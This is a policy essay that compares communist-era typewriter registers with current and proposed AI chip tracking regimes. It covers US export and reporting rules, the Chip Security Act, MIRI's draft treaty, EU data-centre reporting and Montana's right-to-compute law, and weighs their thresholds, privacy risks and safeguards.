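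Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposed recording amounts of computation as well. The custodians of AI hardware would tell a national agency and an international one how much computation they had used. Later, the hardware would send its own usage figures directly to the international agency, so inspectors could compare them with the custodians' reports.

### The American reporting rule of 2023

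The United States briefly had the beginnings of a register. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement covered clusters in a single data centre that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the usual 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit, and few if any sites were that big in 2023.

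The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rules.

Meanwhile, senators led by Mitt Romney had tried to make a similar requirement law. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have required owners of data centres above the same threshold to report the location and the owner's name, but not to list chips or serial numbers. Companies that sold advanced chips or cloud computing to foreign customers would have had to record each customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owner. Anyone who failed to comply could have been fined up to $1 million a day.

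The Romney bill would have let officials license the release of AI models, but not hardware. Officials could have banned a model that posed a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risk. They would have had to explain the decision, and the developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

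Another Senate bill, from 2025, called for a plan with proposals for continuously monitoring hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A register would be one obvious way to do that, though the bill left the matter open.

### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Most of the current interest in tracking chips comes from concern about smuggling. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and people have been getting around the restrictions since. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse, removed labels with hair dryers and attached them elsewhere. This could have fooled an inspector who counted boxes and read the numbers on them.

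The Washington Examiner also describes an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, roughly nine times the price of an H100, so the 600 items were more likely servers containing several chips each.

The main response in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) explains that the bill gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman,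 Brian Mast, wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which covers advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Within a year of the bill becoming law, each chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether anyone has diverted it. The Commerce Department could choose from several kinds. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), these include site inspections, written assurances from the company and location signals from the chip.

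Companies would have to tell the department when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. The compulsory record would therefore mainly list problems. Section 6(c) would also let the department keep a real register, with the location and end user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman, who supports the bill, complains that this register is optional.

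Rehman also notes that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler who knew the date could return the chips in time. The dummy servers suggest this is a serious weakness. Random visits or signals from the chips would be harder to prepare for.

The Chip Security Act would need few government staff. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost at $12 million between 2026 and 2031, which might pay for a dozen officials. Exporters and their customers would evidently do most of the checking.

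By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a slate of chip measures for the defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. In June Mast had also filed an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives that would require a licence to export advanced chips to countries of concern, but the licence would not restrict which Americans may own them.

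### How a chip can show where it is

The usual design for a location signal times a chip's reply to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds can't have come from more than 100t kilometres away.

Suppose a company in Malaysia has bought an AI chip, and the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds even on a perfectly straight cable. A slow reply would not prove that the chip had been moved, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

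This check reveals much less than the address in a Romanian militia file. It shows that the chip is somewhere in a large circle, which is enough to rule out China but not to find a particular building. Using several servers would narrow the area. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another machine near the server could then respond in the smuggled chip's place.

The industry disagrees about how practical the tracking requirements are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called them potentially infeasible. Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America. Foster admits that Nvidia never put this in writing.

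### A treaty that starts at 17 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants much broader controls. It argues that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty intended to prevent this. The United States and China would lead the treaty and form its first Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and coordinate inspections.

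The treaty would apply to any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. All such sets would have to be in declared facilities, which are data centres that governments have reported to the technical body and opened to monitoring. Nvidia commonly sells H100s in servers of eight. A firm with two servers would be exactly at the limit and would not have to declare them, but a third server in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the treaty. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The capacity threshold in the American rule of 2023 was about 6,300 times higher than the treaty's.

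Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. There is also a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. The definition can include hardware repurposed for AI, so 54 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each would probably exceed the limit if they were in one room.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long a forbidden training run would take with that many chips. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². At 8-bit precision and half of full speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

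Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to drop from 16 to eight, the figure that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI had suggested a few months earlier in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need the approval of both the United States and China.

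Better training methods would also make a fixed limit less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To stay equally strict, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years, and after three years a single chip would exceed it. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues write that without those restrictions, ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring such computers morally undesirable.

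### What individuals could own

An individual could own up to 16 H100s without declaring them and use them for smaller training runs without approval. The very few people who own more would have to report their chips to their own government, as companies would.

Chip owners would keep legal ownership but usually lose physical possession. The draft treaty lets large data centres stay where they are if they accept monitoring, but Scher and colleagues expect governments to move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into bigger sites. The owners would then use their chips remotely, much as cloud customers do. Governments could also buy the chips or offer cheap electricity to encourage cooperation. For the United States, the draft's commentary mentions eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation.

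Single chips are a harder case because someone could assemble a secret cluster by buying them one at a time. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues considered registering every sale of a chip as powerful as an H100 but left this out because they expected few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments had listed the large clusters.

A less carefully drafted clause in Article V requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for any planned transfer of AI chips. Read literally, it covers a student selling one second-hand card to a friend. The rest of the article suggests that the rule is meant for chips in declared facilities, but a final treaty would have to make that limit explicit.

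The article sets no penalty for a person who hides chips, so each country would presumably set its own. The suggested ways of finding hidden chips are fairly intrusive. They include checking sales records and power consumption, interviewing technicians, and having police officers pose as buyers or sellers. Whistleblowers who reported concealed chips could get asylum abroad.

### Inspectors, and military data centres

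The technical body would monitor declared facilities continuously. It could choose from on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and job records that it could check by rerunning the jobs. It could also require equipment that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

Governments could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site elsewhere. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, but no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so while the United States and China were its only members, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would also use its own intelligence services to verify compliance, and an unexplained veto would look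 suspicious.

The treaty would cover military and intelligence data centres, but Article VII allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automation and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues included this to make the treaty acceptable to governments, and admit that different rules for different sites might look unfair. Poland likewise put the state's own duplicators under separate rules.

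The timetable is optimistic. Article V gives countries 120 days to find, list and consolidate all clusters above the limit. The schedule in an appendix has them monitoring sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth, but allows two years to find the smallest. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to locate. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally, a tenfold range that shows how much countries would have to discover to compile a register.

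### One chip from factory to scrapping

Suppose the treaty is in force, and a drug company in Lyon orders three servers with a total of 24 AI chips. One of these chips is made at a factory in Taiwan, where monitors coordinated by the technical body follow it through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. The factory gives it a serial number, and the technical body tracks the sale to Lyon. Sales between member countries have a presumption of approval, so the company should get its servers unless there is a special objection.

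The company reports its cluster to the French government. France then adds the cluster to the national register that it sends to the technical body. The entry gives the cluster's location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The treaty's list of contents does not include the owner's name, although the French authorities would know it from the company's report. France must update the register at least every 90 days.

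The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered, so both governments would know where the Lyon company's chips were. The company might no longer have them, because France could move a cluster as small as 24 chips to a larger data centre.

If the company sells the chip to a laboratory in Ghent after three years, France notifies the technical body at least 14 days before the move. The technical body has to approve the move, inspectors may watch it, and both governments coordinate the route and the handover. Romanian offices, by contrast, could report a typewriter's move after it had happened.

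A broken chip counts as a working chip on the register until officials have overseen its destruction. The government then submits a destruction certificate, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. Romania's rule for scrapped typewriters was looser because it covered only their type.

If the Chip Security Act were in force instead, the American exporter would keep its sales records, and the chip would undergo some form of location check in France and later in Belgium. The Commerce Department would learn of any failed check, and it might already have the chip's location and end user on file if it had used its optional power to record them. The bill would not have applied if the company had bought the same chip for an office in Boston.

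### The EU, China and the superintelligence ban

The European Union comes closest to having a register of data centres. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, those with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report every year to a European database. That is enough power for at most about 700 H100s at 700 watts each, so the threshold is far lower than the American one. The reports include the names of the owner and operator, the location and the energy use, but no list of chips. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers to notify the European Commission about very large models, whatever hardware they used.

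China does not appear to have a public register of AI chips either. Shavit notes that its internet regulator has a registry of recommendation algorithms. In May 2025 the industry ministry announced a common system of identifiers for the country's public computing resources, mainly to help customers find and share spare capacity. These identifiers could later form the basis of a register. China is suspicious of American tracking, and in July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained location or remote shutdown features.

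The strictest American AI bill apparently would not create a register of chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would monitor the most advanced AI systems at every stage. It would probably need to know where the big clusters were to find a secret project, but the summary mentions chips only indirectly, through export controls.

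### The proposals compared

The permissions in these measures cover exports, large training runs, the release of models and, in the draft treaty, transfers of chips. None of the measures clearly requires an ordinary person to get permission before buying a single chip, the way Romania did for a typewriter.

| | Threshold | Owner data | Location | Licensing power | Inspection | State and military compute |
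| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s | Name of whoever reports | Yes | None over ownership | None; reports only | No general exemption stated |
| Romney bill, 2024 (lapsed) | Same | Owner's name | Yes | Over release of models | None for data centres; fines | No exemption stated |
| Chip Security Act, 2026 committee text (pending) | Any covered advanced chip sent abroad | End user, if Commerce keeps the optional record | Checks abroad; optional record | None over domestic ownership | Audits are one option | Chips that stay in the US not covered |
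| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 (not adopted) | More than 16 H100s, or their memory | Reported to national authorities | Yes, with serial numbers | Over transfers and larger training runs | Continuous, plus up to 20 challenge inspections per country a year | Covered, with lighter checks at sensitive sites |
| EU data-centre reporting (in force) | 500 kilowatts | Owner and operator | Yes | None | No routine inspection of chips | Defence and civil protection exempt |

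## Whether the typewriter precedent applies to AI chips

The argument from typewriters to AI chips has roughly four premises:

- AI chips are general-purpose hardware, so a rule about them reaches every use, harmless or not.
- Officials who run a register gain discretion over who may own the hardware.
- The records outlive the purpose for which the government collected them.
- The state exempts its own machines.

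If the typewriter precedent applies to AI chips, a register meant to detect dangerous training runs could become a tool of political control. Supporters of registers answer that AI chips are expensive, made by few firms and mostly owned by large companies, and that a list of chips need not reveal how anyone uses them.

### Who has made the comparison

Few people seem to have compared the typewriter laws with chip registers. The closest comparison is Pessimists Archive's *Remember Typewriter Licenses?*, which Human Progress republished. It lists the Romanian rules and ends by recommending them as context for the debate over large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but does not mention chips.

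A reader's comment under the article compares typewriter licences to the licences that some American states require for hair braiding. The comparison weakens the precedent, because hair-braiding licences keep people out of a trade but nobody thinks they silence dissidents. If typewriter licences were similar, they would offer no special warning about chips.

Critics of chip controls more often warn of a surveillance state than mention typewriters. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, under which the United States and China would slow AI development together and track AI chips so that neither could cheat. Several people called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post replies to them in detail and defends the plan, but its author, Scott Alexander,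 had helped the same group write an earlier scenario.

### What a rule about chips reaches

The AI researcher François Chollet made the general-purpose objection in 2023 without mentioning typewriters. In a passage that Willison quotes, he predicted that limits on the size or compute of AI models would age badly, and compared them to limits on the size of databases or the number of transistors in electronics.

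Chollet is right about the hardware. The same AI chip can train a chatbot, search for new drugs or forecast the weather, and its entry in a register would look the same in each case. But Romania's rules covered people who typed at home, while a chip register would list almost nobody who uses AI, because most users reach the chips over the internet.

This keeps users out of the government's file, but it also leaves them dependent on the few owners who are in it. If Romania had had only five typewriters, each shared by more than four million people, the militia could have controlled everybody's typing by pressuring the five owners, without collecting type samples or visiting people's homes.

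Under Plan A, AI chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that let either China or the United States stop the chips from running at any time. This would be even quicker than confiscating a typewriter, which a Romanian officer had to do in person.

A rule about hardware can also fail to cover what it is meant to control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that AI systems' abilities increasingly depend on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, and that rules based on training compute may quickly become out of date. A chip register would be less affected by this than a limit on training runs, because it lists chips whether they train models or run them, but it would be less useful for identifying which chips matter.

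### Cost and concentration

The biggest difference between the two cases is that a chip register can leave out nearly everyone and still serve its purpose, because a single AI chip is not enough to train a dangerous model, at least for now. One typewriter was enough to start the *Chronicle of Current Events*, so a threshold of 17 typewriters would have made the militia's register miss its main target.

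AI chips are also much easier to track from the point of manufacture because so few places can make them. Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* counts fewer than two dozen facilities in the world that can produce advanced AI chips, whereas Polish printers could replace a screen-printing frame in an afternoon.

Astral Codex Ten adds that an H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper computer doesn't contain one. Linking many weaker chips over the internet works badly. The largest successful such training run reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and even that run used AI chips, spread across different places. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers.

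Prices are a weaker protection in the long run. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year. At $40,000 each, 16 H100s cost $640,000. If prices keep falling at that rate, the same computing power will cost about $108,000 after five years and $18,000 after ten, which a small business such as a dentist's practice could afford. Unless the government raised it, a threshold that catches only large companies today would catch many small ones too.

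### How far a 16-chip limit would have to fall

Better training methods, by contrast, call for a lower threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the 16-H100 limit in MIRI's draft treaty must fall to 16/rᵗ chips after t years to keep covering that capability. At the threefold annual rate MIRI cites, the limit after three years would be 16/27, or about 0.6 of a chip.

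*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate was based on more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023.

| Compute needed halves every | Yearly factor | Limit after one year | After two years | After three years | Limit reaches one chip after |
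| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8 | 8.8 chips | 4.9 | 2.7 | 56 months |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 32 months |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 3.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 30 months |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20 months |

Sixteen is 2⁴, so the limit reaches a single chip after four halvings, however fast they happen. Using the measured estimate instead of the assumed one delays that by only two months.

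The data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed a lot since then. It could also be slower for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argued that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. If this is right, the treaty's limit could stay at 16 for longer than the table suggests.

A limit of 0.6 of an H100 would cover some home computers. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, does very roughly a fifth to two-fifths as many operations per second as an H100, depending on how one counts. Two or three of these cards in one computer would exceed the limit, and a single card would exceed a limit of 0.1. The government would then have to let the limit become outdated or register the computers of people who play games, edit films and write, and the typewriter precedent fits that kind of registration very well.

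The treaty's drafters would try to avoid the choice by restricting research into better methods. Under Plan A, if the world seemed likely to make about twice as much consumer hardware as it does now, governments could instead cap production and let companies trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s if AI does not speed up economic growth, and stresses that buyers would pay a tax but would not need a licence.

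A tax is much milder than a register, since nobody has to record who bought a laptop. But it would still fall on every use of a computer, and a state can restrict copying by controlling supplies, as Poland did with its stencil rules. A chip redesigned to block certain calculations would not require an owner's name either, but somebody would have to decide which calculations to block and could later add more.

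### Discretion over who may own chips

According to Pessimists Archive, the Romanian police had discretion over who could own a typewriter. People had to apply in writing even to keep one they already had. If the police later withdrew the licence, the owner had ten days to sell the machine to a state-run shop and could appeal only once. Anyone who broke the rules risked losing the typewriter and paying a fine of about $240.

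Governments already have wide discretion over the sale of AI chips abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that an American export rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers, with almost free access to chips for the first and strict caps for the second. A company's tier also depended on the home country of its ultimate parent, according to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The rule would therefore have treated the Swedish carmaker Volvo as Chinese and denied it access, even if it had done nothing wrong, because Geely owns most of it. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

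The discretion soon returned in another form. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the same administration required chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to ensure that those customers checked their own. Chipmakers also had to certify the physical security of the sites receiving the chips. These rules came with a plan to sell certain chips to China and drew almost no complaints. They took effect without a general register of owners, so stopping a register would not stop officials from deciding who gets chips.

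Domestically, Plan A would require large buyers to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling chips. Alexander compares this with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, and each sale to a patient is recorded in a state database. A 30-day supply of Xanax still costs only $14. The controls cause extra paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but they have not produced a police state.

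The comparison with pharmacies is good evidence that a government can register an industry without controlling everyone's life. It is weaker evidence about political control, because people don't use medicines to publish opinions. AI companies run systems that answer millions of people's questions about elections and wars, which gives officials a political motive to control them that they don't have with pharmacies.

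Suppose a company's chatbot keeps giving answers that embarrass the government, and the company needs permission to buy 5,000 second-hand chips from a competitor. An official could delay the purchase by sending the paperwork back for one mistake after another. The company would probably guess the reason but could not prove it. In much the same way, East German officials could cite a paper shortage to refuse a choir permission to print its programme.

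Alexander estimates that the chip industry would move from roughly the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries. His estimate blends his own guess (40th to 75th), a chip expert's (20th to 95th), and the AI model Claude Fable's (60th to 97th). All three guesses are that the rules would get stricter, but they agree on very little else, and none of them measures how often an official would abuse the rules.

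### Whether a register would reveal content

A register listing only chips' serial numbers and addresses would not show what the chips compute. In this respect it would be much less intrusive than Romania's typewriter register, which included type samples so that texts could be traced to machines. A chatbot's answer can't be traced to the chip that produced it unless the company keeps a log.

Some proposals go further than listing who owns advanced chips. Asterisk describes a system that would also track what the chips were used for. Under Plan A, data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and it would have to be possible to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Publishing the size of a training run would not reveal anyone's private text, but a proof about code could expose trade secrets.

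Export controls have come closer to revealing content. According to SemiAnalysis, the rule of January 2025 required cloud companies to track what customers did with clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, to make sure that nobody was training a leading model for a Chinese company. SemiAnalysis wrote that this made customer confidentiality "effectively illegal". The claim sounds exaggerated for the average customer, who rents far fewer chips. But the rule shows that a government that starts by asking where chips are will soon want to know what they are doing, because a chip's location doesn't reveal whether it is being used for a forbidden training run or a weather forecast.

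For ordinary users, the AI companies' own records are the more serious risk to privacy. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided not to. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned the company to discuss when it should report people.

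OpenAI could read those conversations without any chip register, and a government that wants them can go to the company, which usually stores the text with the user's account. A chip register would add very little to this kind of surveillance. Plan A would even reduce it, since the plan calls for consumer AI services to keep no data about their users' conversations.

### Records that outlive their purpose

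The communist registers are a limited precedent because they were political from the start. In 1950 Romania apparently planned to confiscate typewriters as soon as people had registered them. This case shows how a repressive government uses a register it designed for repression, but not how a register created for harmless purposes is later abused by whoever gains control of it, which is what critics of chip registers should fear in a democracy. The printer records at Europol did spread to new uses, but these were still police investigations of documents.

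The evidence from Norway and the Netherlands does not show that the German occupiers used radio licence lists to find the radios they confiscated. Norwegians had paid a licence fee since the 1920s, and the occupiers later took their radios so that they could not listen to broadcasts from London. Such use of the lists would be the missing case of a register set up to collect a fee and later used for confiscation.

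The German occupiers introduced the Dutch listening fee. According to offshoreradio.info's *Onderzoek naar inning luistergelden in 1951* (2023), parliament rejected a fee in 1927, and the war prevented a version it approved in 1940 from taking effect. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the country for Germany, imposed a fee on all households that December and had the post office collect it. In 1943, when the occupiers ordered people to hand in their radios, the licence department sent out the notices that EHRI catalogues as *Circulaires van de chef van Bureel A van de Afdeling Luistervergunningen*. These notices concerned radios and licences in general, and do not prove that anyone searched the lists for owners.

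People in the Netherlands worried about radio dealers' customer records. Budde's *War Year 1943* tells how his father Herman, who worked at the town hall in Ootmarsum, learned from a secret letter that radios would be confiscated. Herman told a dealer in a nearby village to destroy or hide the book that listed his customers. The affair led to Herman's arrest and imprisonment. EHRI's *Stukken betreffende het in beslag nemen van radiotoestellen* describes a file that holds papers on the confiscation and registers of radio sales, so officials probably did collect some dealers' books.

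If the Germans used the books to find owners, they did not do it thoroughly. *Beschlagnahmung Radiogeräte* reports that they got 840,000 of 1.2 million radios, or 70 per cent, and that people hid the rest. In DBNL's *Typiste, 28 jaar*, an Amsterdam typist wrote in June 1943 that her household kept its good radio in the attic during the day and brought it down in the evening. She thought the authorities had too much to sort through to check everyone, though she expected to give in if the checks were strict.

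The Norwegian evidence is thinner. WWII Norge's *August 1941* dates the confiscation to 2 August and notes that members of the Norwegian Nazi party could keep their radios. According to Statistics Norway, collection of the licence fee had changed hands only a month earlier, but this was the last step in a reorganisation that had begun the previous November. The state police kept a card index of radios and people reported to the police, which Digitalarkivet catalogues as *Stapo, kartotek over anmeldte og radioapparater*. The cards could have come from licence lists, informers or the confiscation itself. In Jersey, for comparison, house searches followed anonymous letters, according to Jerripedia's *Radio use during the German Occupation*.

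The Dutch population registers listed people, not machines, but they are a far better example of how a harmless register can be misused when someone else takes control of it. Before the war, municipalities recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes. The German occupiers used these records, along with a compulsory registration of Jews in 1941, to organise deportations, and about three-quarters of the country's Jews were murdered. In March 1943 a resistance group attacked the Amsterdam registry to destroy the cards.

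For chips, the danger is mostly to small owners. A data centre with 100,000 chips is an enormous building with its own power supply, and a hostile government could find it without a register. Someone with 20 chips in a rented room is in the same position as the Amsterdam typist with a radio in the attic, and an old list would make that person much easier to find. Even without a government register, the seller would have a record of the sale, as the Dutch radio dealers did.

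### Exemptions for the state

Poland put state-owned duplicators under separate rules, and East Germany let state enterprises print internal material without permits. The chip proposals make milder exceptions for state users, such as the lighter checks on military data centres in MIRI's draft treaty.

The exemption matters more for chips than it did for typewriters. A ministry's unregistered typewriter did not threaten the censorship system, but a defence ministry with 100,000 unregistered AI chips could carry out the kind of training run that the register is meant to detect, and would then have a powerful model that nobody else was allowed to build. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a reader complains that politicians like stories about violent members of the public and dislike warnings about how politicians themselves might abuse power.

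Alexander has a similar worry about Plan A, which from 2030 would ban the training of new open-weight models, the kind anyone can download and run. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models so that competitors in other countries could build equally good ones. He admits that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty to publish. The company or the government could then have anyone cut off from a company's model, and there would be no independent copy to use instead.

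He also argues that leaving AI unregulated risks concentrating power too. If one company wins the race, it could take a huge share of the economy, and its government would want a part in that. This is a fair reply to people who count only the risks of regulation. But the argument supports controls that bind governments as firmly as companies, whereas a treaty that the United States and China enforce on each other would leave both governments in a very strong position.

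### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to record very little. The Dutch registers did so much damage because they had a field for religion. A chip register could list the type and number of chips, the site and the responsible company, and leave out customers and uses. The register would then hold nothing an official could use for political purposes. Such a list would not be enough to detect a forbidden training run, so inspectors would still have to look at some data centres. They could leave their findings out of the register and delete them after a set time.

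*OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have an international non-profit keep the register instead of a government, and would limit the register to chips that could form a significant part of a dangerous training run. A non-profit could refuse an informal request for a copy, though the printer manufacturers of the 1990s did not refuse the informal requests they received. It would find it harder to resist a court order or a police raid, because its staff and computers would have to be in some country. MIRI's draft treaty would instead pass all the information to the American and Chinese governments.

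Owners could also go to court, and large companies can pay for lawyers more easily than an individual typewriter owner could. But courts are slow and chips lose value quickly. If a company waits 18 months for a ruling and prices fall by 30 per cent a year, chips that were worth $10 million at the start will be worth about $5.9 million at the end. An official could do most of the harm just by making the company wait. Automatic approval when officials miss a deadline would help owners more than a right of appeal.

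Both the records and the law could be set to expire. Romanian offices kept type samples for five years. A chip register could delete an entry once officials had confirmed that the chip was scrapped. The law could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it. By the calculation above, a limit set at 16 chips would cover a single chip after about the same time, so legislators would have to vote openly on whether to include home computers. The emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would let one official temporarily lower the limit without such a vote.

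Requiring governments to register their own chips under the same rules as private owners may be the hardest safeguard to enforce, because a state can leave a secret data centre off the register. A treaty partner has a strong reason to look for such omissions, so the safeguard is more credible in an agreement between the United States and China than in a domestic register in either country. It would also give officials a reason to keep the rules manageable, since their own departments would have to follow them.

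None of these safeguards would bind a new government willing to change the law. Romania ordered its first typewriter register only two and a half years after the communists took full power. Such a government could misuse any information already collected, so a high threshold and short entries protect people better than courts or an independent holder.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to stop restrictive rules in advance. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. It requires state government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This closely resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to limits on constitutional rights. The law also requires risk management policies for AI systems that control critical infrastructure.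 Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution.

A Montana licence for home computers on the Romanian model would very likely fail this test, because a vague fear about public order is not a narrowly tailored reason. A register without licensing is a harder case. The state could argue that a duty to report 10,000 chips does not restrict ownership, and the owner could answer that fines for late reports do. A court's decision might depend on whether officials could use the register to refuse anything.

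Montana's law has a much bigger limit, because a state cannot override federal law. It would not stop the Chip Security Act, a federal register, or a treaty that the United States had joined and put into law. It mainly restrains Montana's own government, which seems unlikely to be the first to register AI chips.

Astral Codex Ten doesn't discuss Montana, but its replies to the surveillance charge also apply here. It says that nobody has proposed taking away people's laptops or phones. It also says that Americans already accept closer monitoring for less important reasons, since a bank knows who sold its customer a $9.99 sandwich and may alert the government if the seller is from Iran. The first reply is sound as long as the threshold stays high. The second is weaker, because supporters of a right to compute may well object to both kinds of monitoring.

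Supporters of chip controls could also try to meet Montana's test. Preventing a catastrophe is about as compelling as a government interest can be, if a court believes the danger is real. Narrow tailoring would then depend largely on the threshold for registration. A register that started at 100,000 chips would affect a few very large companies, and the government could probably defend it. The government would have more trouble justifying a threshold of 17 chips, and far more justifying one of 0.6.
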